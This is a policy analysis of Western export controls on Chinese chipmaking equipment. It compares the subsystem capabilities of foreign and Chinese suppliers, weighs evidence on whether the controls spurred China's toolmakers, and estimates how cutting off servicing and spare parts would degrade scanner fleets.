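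No later report has shown the prototype printing a wafer. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware listed a first exposed wafer among the signs of progress to look for. It also noted that nobody had confirmed earlier Chinese media stories about a Huawei EUV scanner entering trial production in 2025.

China could also try to avoid the parts it can't make. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator, in a ring 100 to 150 metres around. This would replace the tin source, but the scanner would still need the mirrors. A Chinese machine called Xizhi draws circuits directly on the wafer with a beam of electrons, so it needs neither a mask nor projection optics. But advanced chipmaking requires speed as well as precision, and EUV is the only technology that offers both, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*.

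### Inside an etch tool

An etch tool is a vacuum chamber that fills with plasma, a gas of charged particles. The plasma attacks the material that the photoresist leaves exposed and turns it into a gas, which pumps remove. The most advanced tools have to stop etching at the right atomic layer across billions of features. Each subsystem affects how evenly the tool etches the wafer.

The radio-frequency generator supplies the power that makes the plasma. Like the inverters that Pakistan bought, it is a power supply with other industrial uses. It normally works into a standard resistance of 50 ohms, but the plasma's resistance is different and changes with the gas and pressure. If the plasma behaves like a simple resistance of Z ohms, the share of power that bounces back is

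((Z − 50) / (Z + 50))²

When the plasma's impedance is 150 ohms, a quarter of the generator's power never reaches it. A matching network between the generator and the chamber corrects this and must adjust as conditions change. The American firms MKS and Advanced Energy are the best-known makers of generators, and the Chinese company Injet also sells them to toolmakers. Making a generator is ordinary electrical engineering, but controlling fast pulses of power in the most advanced tools is harder.

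The chuck holds the wafer with electric charge, because suction doesn't work in a vacuum. It also controls the wafer's temperature, which affects how fast each area etches. Chucks are hard to make because the ceramic must stay flat, heat evenly and shed no particles after months next to the plasma. Japanese ceramics firms such as NGK and Shinko make them, and some toolmakers make their own. The Chinese firm U-Precision, which makes stages for scanners, also sells chucks.

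Gas flow controllers measure and adjust the flow of gases into the chamber. A chipmaker develops its recipes on one type of controller and can get different results if a replacement reads slightly high or reacts more slowly. Horiba of Japan is a leading supplier, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura owns the controller maker Sevenstar.

Vacuum pumps sit further from the wafer. Edwards of Britain and Ebara of Japan are major suppliers, and KYKY makes pumps in China. Valves seal the chamber and regulate its pressure, and must open and close many thousands of times without releasing dust. VAT of Switzerland is the leading maker, and Kinglai is among the Chinese suppliers.

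The plasma also wears away parts of the chamber, including the silicon or quartz ring around the wafer, so factories need a steady supply of replacements. Many ceramics firms and machine shops can make them from drawings or samples. China's Fortune Precision supplies machined parts to toolmakers.

There is little public evidence about the quality of these Chinese parts, and AI Futures Project lists the state of China's sub-component development as an open question. *Revolutionizing China's semiconductor supply chain*, by the French market research firm Yole Group, suggests that subsystems closer to the wafer are harder to replace. It expected Chinese suppliers to keep replacing foreign ones, and price competition to spread to vacuum pumps, wafer-handling robots and equipment that cleans waste gases. But it judged that VAT, Horiba and other foreign suppliers of subsystems close to the wafer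 were still in a strong position in China for the medium term. Chipmakers have good reason to avoid an unproven chuck or flow controller, because a bad one can ruin wafers for weeks before anyone notices, whereas a bad pump may stop the machine.

Chinese firms are already competitive in some complete etch tools. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala's *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (2024) described tools for etching insulating layers as relatively mature technology and predicted that the Shanghai firm AMEC would take over the Chinese market for them regardless of Western restrictions. Chinese factories often install a domestic tool next to a foreign one and run the same experiments on both until the results match. The foreign tool serves as a reference, which helps a toolmaker whose own parts are slightly different.

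Cryogenic etch, which chills the wafer to cut very deep holes for memory chips, was the exception in 2024. Patel and colleagues knew of only two suppliers, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, and no viable Chinese competitor. They said Tokyo Electron's version contained American software and subsystems.

### The subsystems side by side

The gaps in this table are estimates, and those for etch rest on much weaker evidence than those for scanners.

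| Subsystem | Foreign makers | Chinese makers | Gap in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV light source | Cymer, Gigaphoton | RSLaser | Large: in use on older scanners, immersion version still unproven |
| EUV light source | Cymer, with Trumpf lasers | Research groups | Very large: about a sixth of ASML's power at best |
| Projection optics | Zeiss (for ASML only), Nikon (for itself) | Zhiqi, Guowang, Changchun Institute | Very large: scanner at SMIC reportedly has Zeiss lenses |
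| Stages | ASML, VDL | U-Precision | Unclear: claims of breakthroughs without figures |
| Alignment sensors | ASML | Scanner makers themselves | Probably large: no overlay figure for the immersion scanner |
| Radio-frequency generator | MKS, Advanced Energy | Injet | Moderate, wider for the most advanced tools |
| Chuck | NGK, Shinko | U-Precision | Moderate to large |
| Gas flow controller | Horiba | Sevenstar | Moderate |
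| Vacuum pump | Edwards, Ebara | KYKY | Small to moderate, with growing price competition |
| Valve | VAT | Kinglai | Moderate, wider near the wafer |
| Chamber parts | Many | Fortune Precision and others | Small for simple parts |

### Where refusing parts has most effect

In the worked example, the subsystem that takes longest to copy determines the delay. For scanners this is almost certainly the optics. Zeiss already refuses to sell them to anyone except ASML, so a government ban on new lenses would add little. But the lenses still reach China inside the immersion scanners that ASML sells there, and the buyers can use, study or remove them. Whether controls on the optics work therefore depends on controls on whole scanners, and on what happens to the scanners that China already owns.

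Light sources are different because a separate company could legally sell them to a Chinese toolmaker. An American ban on Cymer's sources would achieve little if Japan's Gigaphoton were free to sell its own, so Japan's agreement matters more than the wording of the US rules. In 2021, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the United States and its allies control specialized light sources, laser amplifiers and EUV optics so that Chinese firms could not save years of work by importing them.

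Restricting the Japanese components that already limit the output of Chinese immersion scanners would probably have the quickest effect. If Japan refused to export them, production could fall well short of the 20 machines planned for 2027. The length of the shortage would depend on which components they are, and public reports don't identify them.

Most etch subsystems have several foreign makers and at least one Chinese one. Suppose Chinese firms can already meet 30% of the demand for a subsystem and all foreign suppliers refuse to sell the rest. Under the formula from Clayton and colleagues, the price then rises by about 27% if buyers can switch as easily as they do for ordinary goods, which may be roughly true of pumps. If the subsystem is as hard to replace as financial services, the price rises almost fivefold. Chucks and flow controllers for the most advanced tools probably lie somewhere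 in between. These figures assume that every foreign supplier takes part, so an agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would not be enough for valves and pumps, because the valve maker VAT is Swiss and the pump maker Edwards is British.

The MATCH Act's test of sufficient volume and comparable quality would reflect some of this difference. Chinese pumps might soon pass it, while Chinese immersion optics would fail it for years. Officials would find chucks and generators harder to judge, because an ordinary version may be good enough for most factories but useless in the few that make advanced chips. Controls on these parts would slow China most in the newest etch tools, such as those for cryogenic etch, and would do little to stop AMEC from selling the mature tools it already makes.

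## Have the controls sped up China's own equipment industry?

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly since 2019, when the Dutch government agreed to keep EUV scanners out of China. Critics of the controls think the controls caused much of this growth. If so, the controls delay China less than they seem to. The effect might depend on whether suppliers withhold tools, which removes a Chinese toolmaker's competitors, or parts, which the toolmaker needs to build its own machines.

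### How fast the industry has grown

CSET calculated world market shares from the revenue that companies report to the research firm TechInsights. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese firms' share of sales rose from under 3% to almost 9% in etch and cleaning tools, and from 2% to 7% in deposition tools, which lay thin films on the wafer. Their share barely grew in lithography, and it was still below 1% in atomic layer deposition, the most precise way of laying films. They tied with Japan for the lead in the small market for dry stripping tools, but their main supplier there is Mattson, an American company that the Chinese investor Beijing E-Town bought in 2016.

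The 2025 figure for all tools, 6.5% of the world market, comes from Castellano's *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026), which took it from a market report by his own firm. The figure covers six Chinese companies, whose combined share was 1.2% in 2021 and 5.6% in 2024. Castellano puts the whole market at $41.4 billion, which can't be right, because the same article gives ASML alone revenue of $27.6 billion. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts it at $136.2 billion. The six companies' share of that would be $8.9 billion, which is believable, so the 6.5% may still be right.

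Rankings of toolmakers also need to be read with care. TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, rose to fifth in the world in 2025. The ranking relied partly on estimates, and brokers' forecasts of Naura's revenue ranged from 46.8 to 52 billion yuan, according to Invest in China's *China narrows semiconductor equipment gap*. Naura's later accounts imply revenue of 27.3 billion yuan in the first nine months, so it would have needed 19.5 billion in the last quarter to reach even the lowest forecast, after 11.2 billion in the third quarter.

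Estimates of Chinese firms' share of their home market vary more. For 2023 they range from 9.6%, in Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (CSIS), to the 15% that Bernstein analysts calculated. For 2025, the brokerage Huatai Securities counted 21% in the second quarter, up six points from a year earlier, and forecast 23% for the year, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025). But *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell of CSIS, puts the share at 35%.

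Estimates most likely differ because people are measuring different things. Lee (2026) reports in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, that a Chinese research firm found that Chinese-made tools account for about 23% of Chinese chipmakers' annual spending on new equipment, but 35% of the tools installed in their factories. If both numbers described the same purchases, the average Chinese tool would cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one, which is plausible because the foreign tools include expensive scanners.

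Spending data also support the lower figure. Chinese chipmakers spent $49.3 billion on tools in 2025, according to *半导体设备企业三季报*, Zhang's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. 35% of that would be $17.3 billion, about twice what Castellano's six companies seem to have sold worldwide. Shivakumar and colleagues say that 35% beat the government's 30% target for 2025, but as Allen quotes it, that target applied only to equipment for 20–14 nm chips, which is much harder to make than the average tool.

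Chinese toolmakers' sales grew steadily until recently. The five largest publicly traded Chinese makers of front-end tools grew at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the nine quarters before December 2024, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*. In the first half of 2026, nine of China's ten listed toolmakers raised their revenue by 13.9% to 49.1%, according to Hsiao (2026), *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*.

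| Year | Share of world market | Share of Chinese market | Sales growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Under 3% in etch and cleaning, 2% in deposition: CSET | No figure | No figure |
| 2020 | No figure | Under 7%: McGuire | No figure |
| 2021 | 1.2%: Castellano | No figure | No figure |
| 2022 | No figure | About 10%: TrendForce | No figure |
| 2023 | 3.2%: Allen | 9.6%: Allen; 14%: McGuire | 30% or more: Rhodium Group |
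| 2024 | 5.6%: Castellano | About 15% in the second quarter: Caixin Global | 30% or more until autumn: Rhodium Group |
| 2025 | 6.5%: Castellano | 21% in the second quarter: Caixin Global | 30.5% on average for six firms: Castellano |
| 2026 | No figure | 23%, published in September: Lee | 13.9–49.1% in the first half for nine of ten firms: Hsiao |

The third quarter of 2026 was weaker for some Chinese toolmakers. Naura's revenue had risen by 25% in the first half, according to *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth* (Li, 2026), but in the third quarter it was only 1.3% higher than a year earlier. Worldwide billings for chip equipment rose by 45% in the same quarter, according to SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association. One slow quarter is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, however, because revenue lags behind orders. Customers may test a new tool for 3 to 24 months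 before they accept it. The Shanghai cleaning-tool maker ACM had 88% more orders on its books in September than a year before.

### Public money and purchase rules

The Chinese government supported this industry long before the controls. A 2006 national plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. A 2015 roadmap included targets for a Chinese immersion scanner by 2025 and a Chinese EUV scanner by 2030. Allen notes that Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the broad American controls.

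Much of the subsidy money comes through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which bought a stake in the etch toolmaker AMEC in 2015. According to CSET, the fund's second phase paid for most of the government's investments in toolmakers. Analysts expect the third phase to put more than $47 billion into the chip industry, with equipment, especially lithography, among its priorities. Shivakumar and colleagues cite an estimate of $150 billion in public funding for the whole industry since 2014. Nobody has published a yearly total for toolmakers alone, so we can't check whether subsidies jumped after each round of controls.

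Joanne Chiang, an analyst at TrendForce, says in Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) that Chinese authorities won't license construction of a new chip factory unless it uses a minimum share of domestic tools. A rule like this would raise Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market even if foreign firms could sell freely. Critics of the controls can reply that without them, Beijing might never have imposed the rule.

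### Stockpiling of foreign tools

Foreign toolmakers were also selling more to China in these years. The five largest sold it $38 billion of products and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to Caixin Global. Chinese chipmakers bought 15 to 20 immersion scanners a year in 2021 and 2022, and about 90 in 2024. McGuire says the 2024 purchases were 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold that year.

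Chinese customers were also buying better machines. The average price of the lithography systems China imported rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024. ASML's worldwide prices, excluding EUV, rose by only about 20%, so Rhodium Group attributes most of the increase to a shift towards more advanced models. The trend peaked in the second half of 2023, as Dutch and Japanese restrictions were arriving, and then levelled off. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" all the equipment and spare parts they had bought.

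When Chinese customers stockpile foreign tools ahead of expected controls, Chinese toolmakers lose those orders. Expected controls can therefore help foreign suppliers first and Chinese suppliers only later, once customers have used up their stock. That shift may have started in 2025. Castellano's count, which is narrower than Caixin Global's, shows the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales to China falling from $29.2 billion to $26.8 billion that year. China's share of Applied Materials' revenue fell from 37% to 30%, according to Tom's Hardware, and the company's finance chief said the restrictions had closed off more than a fifth of the Chinese market.

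Customs data overstate the decline in American toolmakers' sales to China, because the companies have moved much of their production for that market abroad. Direct shipments from the United States fell by more than 34% in 2025, to $2 billion. Allen calculates that the three largest toolmakers' sales in China were 1.1 times the value of equipment exports from American factories to China in 2016, and 3.1 times in 2024.

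### Did the controls create the customers?

In a November 2024 CSIS paper, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich wrote that the controls had "turbocharged" Chinese efforts. They blame the breadth of the controls and the United States' decision to impose many of them alone, which made Chinese buyers doubt that American suppliers were reliable. Applied Materials and another American toolmaker, Onto Innovation, paid for the work, and both would gain from looser rules.

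Shivakumar and colleagues add that the controls gave Chinese customers a reason of their own to buy domestic chips and tools, after decades of government pressure had mostly failed to persuade them. Some of the best evidence for this is CSET's data on polishing tools, which flatten the wafer between steps. Chinese firms' share of the world market rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, after the American controls of October 2022. Nearly all of the gain went to Hwatsing, a company founded in 2013 on university research that began in 2000. Hwatsing can hardly have developed its machine in a year because of the controls, but they may well have increased demand for it.

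Allen, whose paper had funding from the RAND Corporation, argues that China wanted its own equipment industry before the controls, and that ambition isn't the same as progress. He points to YMTC, a Chinese memory chipmaker that began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant American control applied to it. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time.

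That example supports both sides. YMTC changed what it bought because it feared future controls, and much of that fear came from the American ban on selling chips to the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. Allen accepts that the controls made Beijing and Chinese firms want home-made tools more, but he doubts that a return to free trade would reduce that demand, or that the industry had lacked demand in the first place.

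Allen also argues that foreign help can build a rival industry faster than foreign refusals do. The United States never controlled the equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates it. Tesla's Shanghai factory buys over 95% of its parts locally, and those suppliers now serve Tesla's Chinese competitors. China's chip toolmakers got similar help until October 2022, while it was still generally legal to sell them important parts and expert advice. But solar equipment is much simpler than chip equipment, as Allen acknowledges, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far Chinese chip tools would have come by now without controls.

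Allen's most relevant data cover research spending at the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers. That spending grew very rapidly from 2015, well before the broad controls, and its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. Allen suggests two explanations. The controls of 2022 and 2023 may have made it harder to get foreign parts and advice, and therefore to turn extra money into better tools. Alternatively, the surge in purchases of foreign tools may have reduced demand for Chinese ones. He says the data aren't enough to determine which is right.

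Rhodium Group takes a middle view. It judges that the controls sped up China's campaign for self-reliance and increased stockpiling, but that even Naura and AMEC remain well behind the leaders in their own specialities. McGuire, who looks at chips instead of tools, judges the controls more favourably. By his count, China's best logic chips were two generations behind in 2019 and three behind in 2025. Both accounts can be true, because when a chipmaker has to replace a good foreign tool with a worse Chinese one, it falls further behind while the Chinese toolmaker gains a sale.

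The industry's own claims are a poor guide to its progress. In April 2024 the head of a leading Chinese toolmaker predicted that domestic tools could replace 80% of imported ones by the end of that year (Noon 2024, *How Washington Can Save its Semiconductor Controls on China*). A year later Chinese chipmakers were still spending more than $26 billion on foreign tools.

### What the comparisons of firms and products found

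Several economists have tried to measure the effect by comparing firms affected by the controls with similar firms that were not. The most careful attempt concerns an older US rule, introduced in 2007, that required licences for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew they were for military use in China. Officials had proposed covering 77 product groups but dropped 18 after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

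The affected firms' imports of the controlled goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% overall, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, compared with the comparison group. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed 361% more patent applications related to those goods. The percentage is large because the base was low, at roughly 0.02 applications per firm each year, and the increase was about 0.07.

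There are also reasons to be cautious about the other findings. When the economists matched the firms more closely, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in research spending did not. They identified the suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule. Officials had dropped products partly because they mattered less to the military or because other countries sold them, so the two groups of goods were not quite alike. Patents also don't prove that a firm can build a working machine. The affected importers' sales fell by 3.4% over the same period.

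Studies of the Entity List disagree about innovation:

- *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers companies on the Chinese stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and reports that listing raised both patent applications and research spending.
- *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised manufacturers' research intensity by 16.58% in the following year, partly through government subsidies.
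- Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, in *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper, found that listed firms produced fewer and worse patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors.

The rise in research intensity may partly reflect falling sales, because researchers usually define intensity as research spending divided by sales. A firm that kept its research spending constant would show a rise of 16.58% if its sales fell by about 14%. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 listed firms with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. It found that listing cut revenue by 58% and employment by 33% on average, without making the firms noticeably less solvent.

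Their method required at least three years of accounts after the listing, so the sample excludes any firm listed after 2022, including the Chinese toolmakers that Washington listed in December 2024. It also excludes firms that closed or stopped reporting soon after their listing.

Comparing listed with unlisted firms also misses the effect that critics of the controls care about most, the growth of Chinese suppliers. If a listed chipmaker replaces its American tools with tools from an unlisted Chinese firm, the toolmaker's gain counts towards the comparison group. This makes the listed firm look worse, and the toolmaker's growth isn't counted as an effect of the controls. Firms like YMTC, which changed their purchases out of fear before any control applied to them, also distort the comparison because they count as unlisted but behave like listed firms.

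### Refusing parts compared with refusing tools

None of these studies separates parts from whole machines. An Entity List entry covers both, as did the 2007 rule. That rule applied to jet engines and their parts, as well as lathes and ball bearings, and Liu and colleagues estimated one effect for all of them. Customs codes distinguish many of these goods, so researchers could repeat the comparison for parts and for whole machines.

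The results still give a hint, because firms that lost an input responded differently from firms that made it at home. Chinese toolmakers are the home suppliers when foreign firms refuse to sell whole tools, but they lose an input when foreign firms refuse to sell parts. If the pattern of 2007 holds, a ban on tools should increase toolmakers' sales, while a ban on parts should push them to do more research but reduce their sales somewhat. That pattern comes from a rule on military use, though, so it may not apply to chip tools.

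Industry data offer a rough test. The controls had been limiting foreign competition for two years when, in December 2024, Washington cut most Chinese toolmakers off from American parts. Rhodium Group expected this to do little damage, because the firms had spent years stockpiling parts and reducing their dependence on American suppliers. The 2025 figures fit that forecast, as Castellano's six companies grew by 30.5% on average, about as fast as the leading firms had grown before. But Japanese and European suppliers could still sell to the Chinese firms, so the figures show only the effect of one country withholding parts.

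Signs of trouble with components appeared in 2026. Naura's gross margin for the first nine months fell from 41.4% to 39.4%, which the company blamed on the rising cost of changing components, discounts, and new products that customers were still testing. It also warned that shortages of certain materials were delaying some deliveries. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that component supply could delay revenue across the industry. AMEC, which the December 2024 listings left out, raised its margin by 2.6 percentage points in the first half and had orders to fill into 2027.

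Parts controls have probably raised some firms' costs, but no one can yet tell how much of the slowdown comes from them. One listed firm's component costs have risen while an unlisted firm's margin has grown, as we would expect if a parts ban were doing damage. But Hwatsing, which is also on the list, reported fast growth in both revenue and profit in the third quarter. The boom that raised world billings by 45% would also have made parts scarce for everyone, with or without the controls. Charles Shi, an analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware, attributes the squeeze on margins to Chinese toolmakers undercutting one another.

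The effect of refusing whole tools is easier to see, and it depends heavily on what Chinese firms could already make. They gained most in polishing, etch and deposition, where they already had products to sell. In EUV, a total ban since 2019 has left them without foreign competition in China, but they still have no product to sell. If Japan and Europe joined the American ban on parts, Chinese pump makers could probably benefit in the same way, but lens makers could not.

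## What happens when spare parts and servicing stop?

A ban on new machines limits how far a rival can expand. A ban on spare parts and servicing reduces what the rival can do with the machines it already owns. The output of a fleet of machines is roughly

good output = N × a × s × y

where N is the number of machines, a is the share of the time they run, s is their speed and y is the share of their product that passes inspection. Refusing new machines holds down N, while refusing parts and service lowers the other three. If each of those falls by 10%, output falls by 27%, although the factory still has every machine.

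### How a machine runs down

According to TrendForce, chipmaking tools need regular calibration, new consumables, software updates, component repairs, and technical help from engineers. ASML has about 10,000 people in customer support. It says that a stopped machine can cost a chipmaker thousands of euros a minute. ASML also says it meets more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours by keeping spares near its customers.

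ASML's *Our business strategy* describes how servicing is organised at an EUV site in Arizona. First-line engineers work on the machine inside the factory. A second-line engineer reads the machine's data remotely, finds the likely cause of a problem and decides what to try next. The local team solves about 95% of problems and passes the rest to specialists elsewhere in the region. Engineers also monitor the data so they can replace parts before they fail.

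When support ends, the effects appear at different speeds. The customer immediately loses remote diagnosis and specialist advice. Consumables last as long as the stockpile. The software keeps working, but nobody fixes its faults or adapts it to new parts. Calibration drifts gradually, so quality can fall long before a machine stops.

Drift is especially harmful to a chipmaker that depends on multi-patterning. Suppose a chip has 12 critical layers and a scanner exposes each one three times, for 36 exposures in total. If 99.5% of chips survive each exposure, 83% survive all of them. If poorer alignment lowers the figure to 98%, only 48% do. In this invented example, a small loss of accuracy nearly halves the output of good chips.

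Owners who run out of spares usually start cannibalising their machines, taking parts from some to repair others. Suppose 100 machines each have five essential modules, and each module has a 10% chance of failing in a year. If nobody moves modules between machines, only 59 machines still work after one year and 21 after three. If engineers pool the surviving modules, about 87 work after one year and nearly 70 after three. A fleet therefore lasts much longer than a single machine would, but only if engineers can swap modules and recalibrate the machines afterwards, so losing the people with those skills may do more harm than losing the parts.

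### Iran's fighters and Russia's airliners

Iran kept a few of its 79 American F-14 fighters flying into the 2020s, although the United States cut off military supplies in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. Iran flew F-14s throughout its eight-year war with Iraq, which began in 1980. Its engineers stripped some aircraft to keep others flying, made some parts themselves and bought others through intermediaries. Iran published no reliable figures on how many could fly at any one time, and outside estimates varied widely.

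The US Navy was the only other operator of the F-14, so Iran had few other sources of parts. After the navy retired its fleet, the Pentagon began shredding the surplus airframes in 2007 to keep their parts from reaching Iran. American officials evidently thought spares were still worth denying 28 years after the embargo began. The embargo had probably reduced the number of aircraft Iran could fly, but it had not grounded the fleet.

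Russia's airlines faced a similar cut-off in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. The United States and the European Union banned exports of aircraft parts to Russia, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support. Russian airlines had hundreds of Western jets, many leased from foreign owners. A Russian law passed that March let the airlines register the leased jets at home and keep flying them. By August, the press reported that airlines had begun stripping some jets for parts. The airlines also bought parts through third countries.

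Russian airlines kept flying. Boeing and Airbus have sold thousands of the same models around the world, so there is a large trade in used parts, and many workshops outside Russia know how to repair them. Safety is harder to judge than the number of flights, because an airline can postpone maintenance for a long time before anything goes wrong.

The F-14 and airliner fleets both kept flying for more than a year or two, partly by giving up some aircraft. ASML's immersion scanners fall between the two cases. They are far more numerous than the F-14s were, but they come from one manufacturer and need much finer calibration than an airliner.

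### Chinese chip plants after October 2022

The American rules of October 2022 barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research stopped selling tools to the memory chipmaker YMTC and stopped supporting the tools it already had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of technical staff from YMTC's plant and paused upgrades, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. ASML told its American employees to stop serving any customer in China until further notice, but the American rule did not cover its other staff.

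The withdrawal also cost the toolmakers money. Applied Materials estimated that the rules would cut its sales by about $400 million in one quarter, according to S&P Global. It expected to sell about $6.4 billion that quarter, so the estimated loss was roughly 6% of what it would otherwise have sold.

YMTC was badly exposed to a cutoff. *Tech War or Phony War* (Fuller, 2023) cites an investment bank's figures showing that Lam and Applied Materials supplied 57% of the etch tools YMTC bought in 2021. The company had tried to stock up on tools and spares in the weeks before the rules took effect, but outsiders did not know whether its own engineers could install and repair them.

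YMTC also lost staff. According to TrendForce, Simon Yang, its chief executive since 2016, stepped down just before the rules, and several American core engineers resigned after them. Silicon UK's *Blacklisted China Chip Giant YMTC Cuts ‘Hundreds’ Of Staff* relays a report that the company was laying off up to 10% of its nearly 6,000 employees. Washington put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022.

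YMTC kept producing, but its progress became uneven. Its memory chips store data in stacked layers, and more layers usually mean more storage in the same area. YMTC's 232-layer chip had been the densest ever made, according to TechInsights' *YMTC's Memory Developments Highlight China's Strong Position*, but a later product had about 70 fewer layers. The company may have been unable to make the taller stack in volume with the tools it had, or it may have chosen a shorter stack because it was cheaper.

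According to 3DTested, YMTC's share of the world market for this type of memory rose from less than 1% in 2020 to more than 5% by 2023, but its progress faltered in the second half of that year. The site quotes an explanation that the company could no longer expand its factories. That also points to the ban on new tools more than to the loss of servicing, because failing machines would have reduced existing output.

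TechNode (2024) reported that by September 2024 YMTC was using Chinese tools for more of its major production steps but still relied on ASML and Lam for key tools. According to Tom's Hardware, YMTC planned a trial line using only Chinese tools for the second half of 2025 and expected a third plant in Wuhan to start mass production in 2027. YMTC therefore needed about two years to adapt, and even then its expansion depended on replacing the missing suppliers.

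SMIC suffered less visible damage. In February 2023 it admitted that its new Beijing plant was behind schedule because it couldn't get enough equipment, according to Fortune (2023). This delayed its growth, but its existing advanced production in Shanghai expanded. By October 2023 its 7 nm lines were approaching 20,000 wafers a month, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. If the American engineers' departure reduced output, it recovered within a year.

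Fuller gives two reasons for the difference. US officials approved many licences for SMIC but treated YMTC strictly, and SMIC also got spare parts for its Shanghai plant through outside vendors, some of them probably its own subsidiaries. One of these vendors was located next to SMIC's Beijing plant.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. The rule applied to Americans, so Lam could legally supply tools made in Malaysia to advanced Chinese plants as long as no American helped make, sell, install or service them, according to SemiAnalysis. The US government narrowed that gap in December 2024. Servicing also continued for some customers well after 2022. TrendForce reported that Applied Materials later had to halt maintenance for some Chinese customers, which cost it $400 million in revenue in its 2025 financial year.

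The Chinese plants are weak evidence for either side. The advanced plants kept running and improved their yields after American support ended, and McGuire credits allied tools and maintenance for this. But ASML's engineers don't normally repair Lam's etch tools, so Chinese engineers, outside contractors or foreign staff of the American companies must have kept the American machines running.

### Would China's immersion scanners stop without ASML?

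The most dramatic forecasts are about scanners. ASML still services its machines in China, and its finance chief confirmed in July 2024 that its employees worked inside Chinese customers' plants, according to TrendForce. In 2023, the company's China president said the business there would focus on maintenance and service and hire more people for that work (Fan, 2023, *ASML China to Focus on Maintenance, Service, President Says*).

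The main forecasts of what would happen if that ended are as follows:

| Source | Forecast without servicing |
|---|---|
| McGuire (2025) | China probably couldn't continue to operate its DUV scanners |
| CNAS (2025) | The fleet would degrade significantly within a year |
| Rhodium Group (2024) | Washington is betting that yields would fall to critically low levels |
| Fuller (2023) | Together with strict licensing, it would eventually push SMIC back from 7 nm to 14 nm |

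Fuller expects the machines to gradually lose the ability to do the most demanding work, whereas McGuire expects them to become unusable. A scanner that can no longer align layers well enough for a 7 nm chip may still print older chips for years.

The evidence behind the forecasts is thin. McGuire gives no source for his. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance, and cites one unnamed expert for the claim that ASML's tools need it about every six months. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute also give six months, but say that ASML "often" does the work on site, so others may do some of it. They argue that the fleet could run indefinitely with continued service.

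According to Bits&Chips, the Dutch government planned in 2024 to let ASML's licences to service its best immersion scanners in China, and to supply spare parts for them, lapse at the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that the machines might become inoperable by 2025 without maintenance and new parts. They didn't, but this did not test the forecast, because ASML was still servicing machines in China in December 2025.

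The decline would probably be slower than that. ASML has centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan where it trains its customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines. Chinese chipmakers had already stockpiled spare parts by 2024. If ASML left China, some of its engineers there might go to work for its former customers, just as former ASML staff went to work on the EUV prototype in Shenzhen.

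Routine servicing may not need many people. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's fleet at several hundred immersion scanners. If there are 300 and each needs a service every six months, that is 600 services a year, or about 12 a week. If each service takes a team of four one week, fewer than 50 engineers could do them all. The team size and duration are guesses, and emergency repairs could easily take more time than scheduled services. CNAS argues that China has few high-end lithography engineers, so maintaining old scanners would take them away from designing new ones. Even if routine servicing needs several times as many engineers, the harder problem is probably finding ones who can deal with unusual faults.

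Chinese plants already do some of this work without ASML. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* summarises a Financial Times report that independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, have installed second-hand or newly made wafer stages, optical elements and sensors in ASML scanners. Some of the parts came from scanners that dealers had taken apart outside China. Current rules let ASML do basic maintenance but not upgrades that improve performance beyond narrow limits, so the plants turned to others. Replacing a stage and restoring the alignment is harder than most routine servicing, so if the report is right, local engineers can do more than the strongest forecasts assume.

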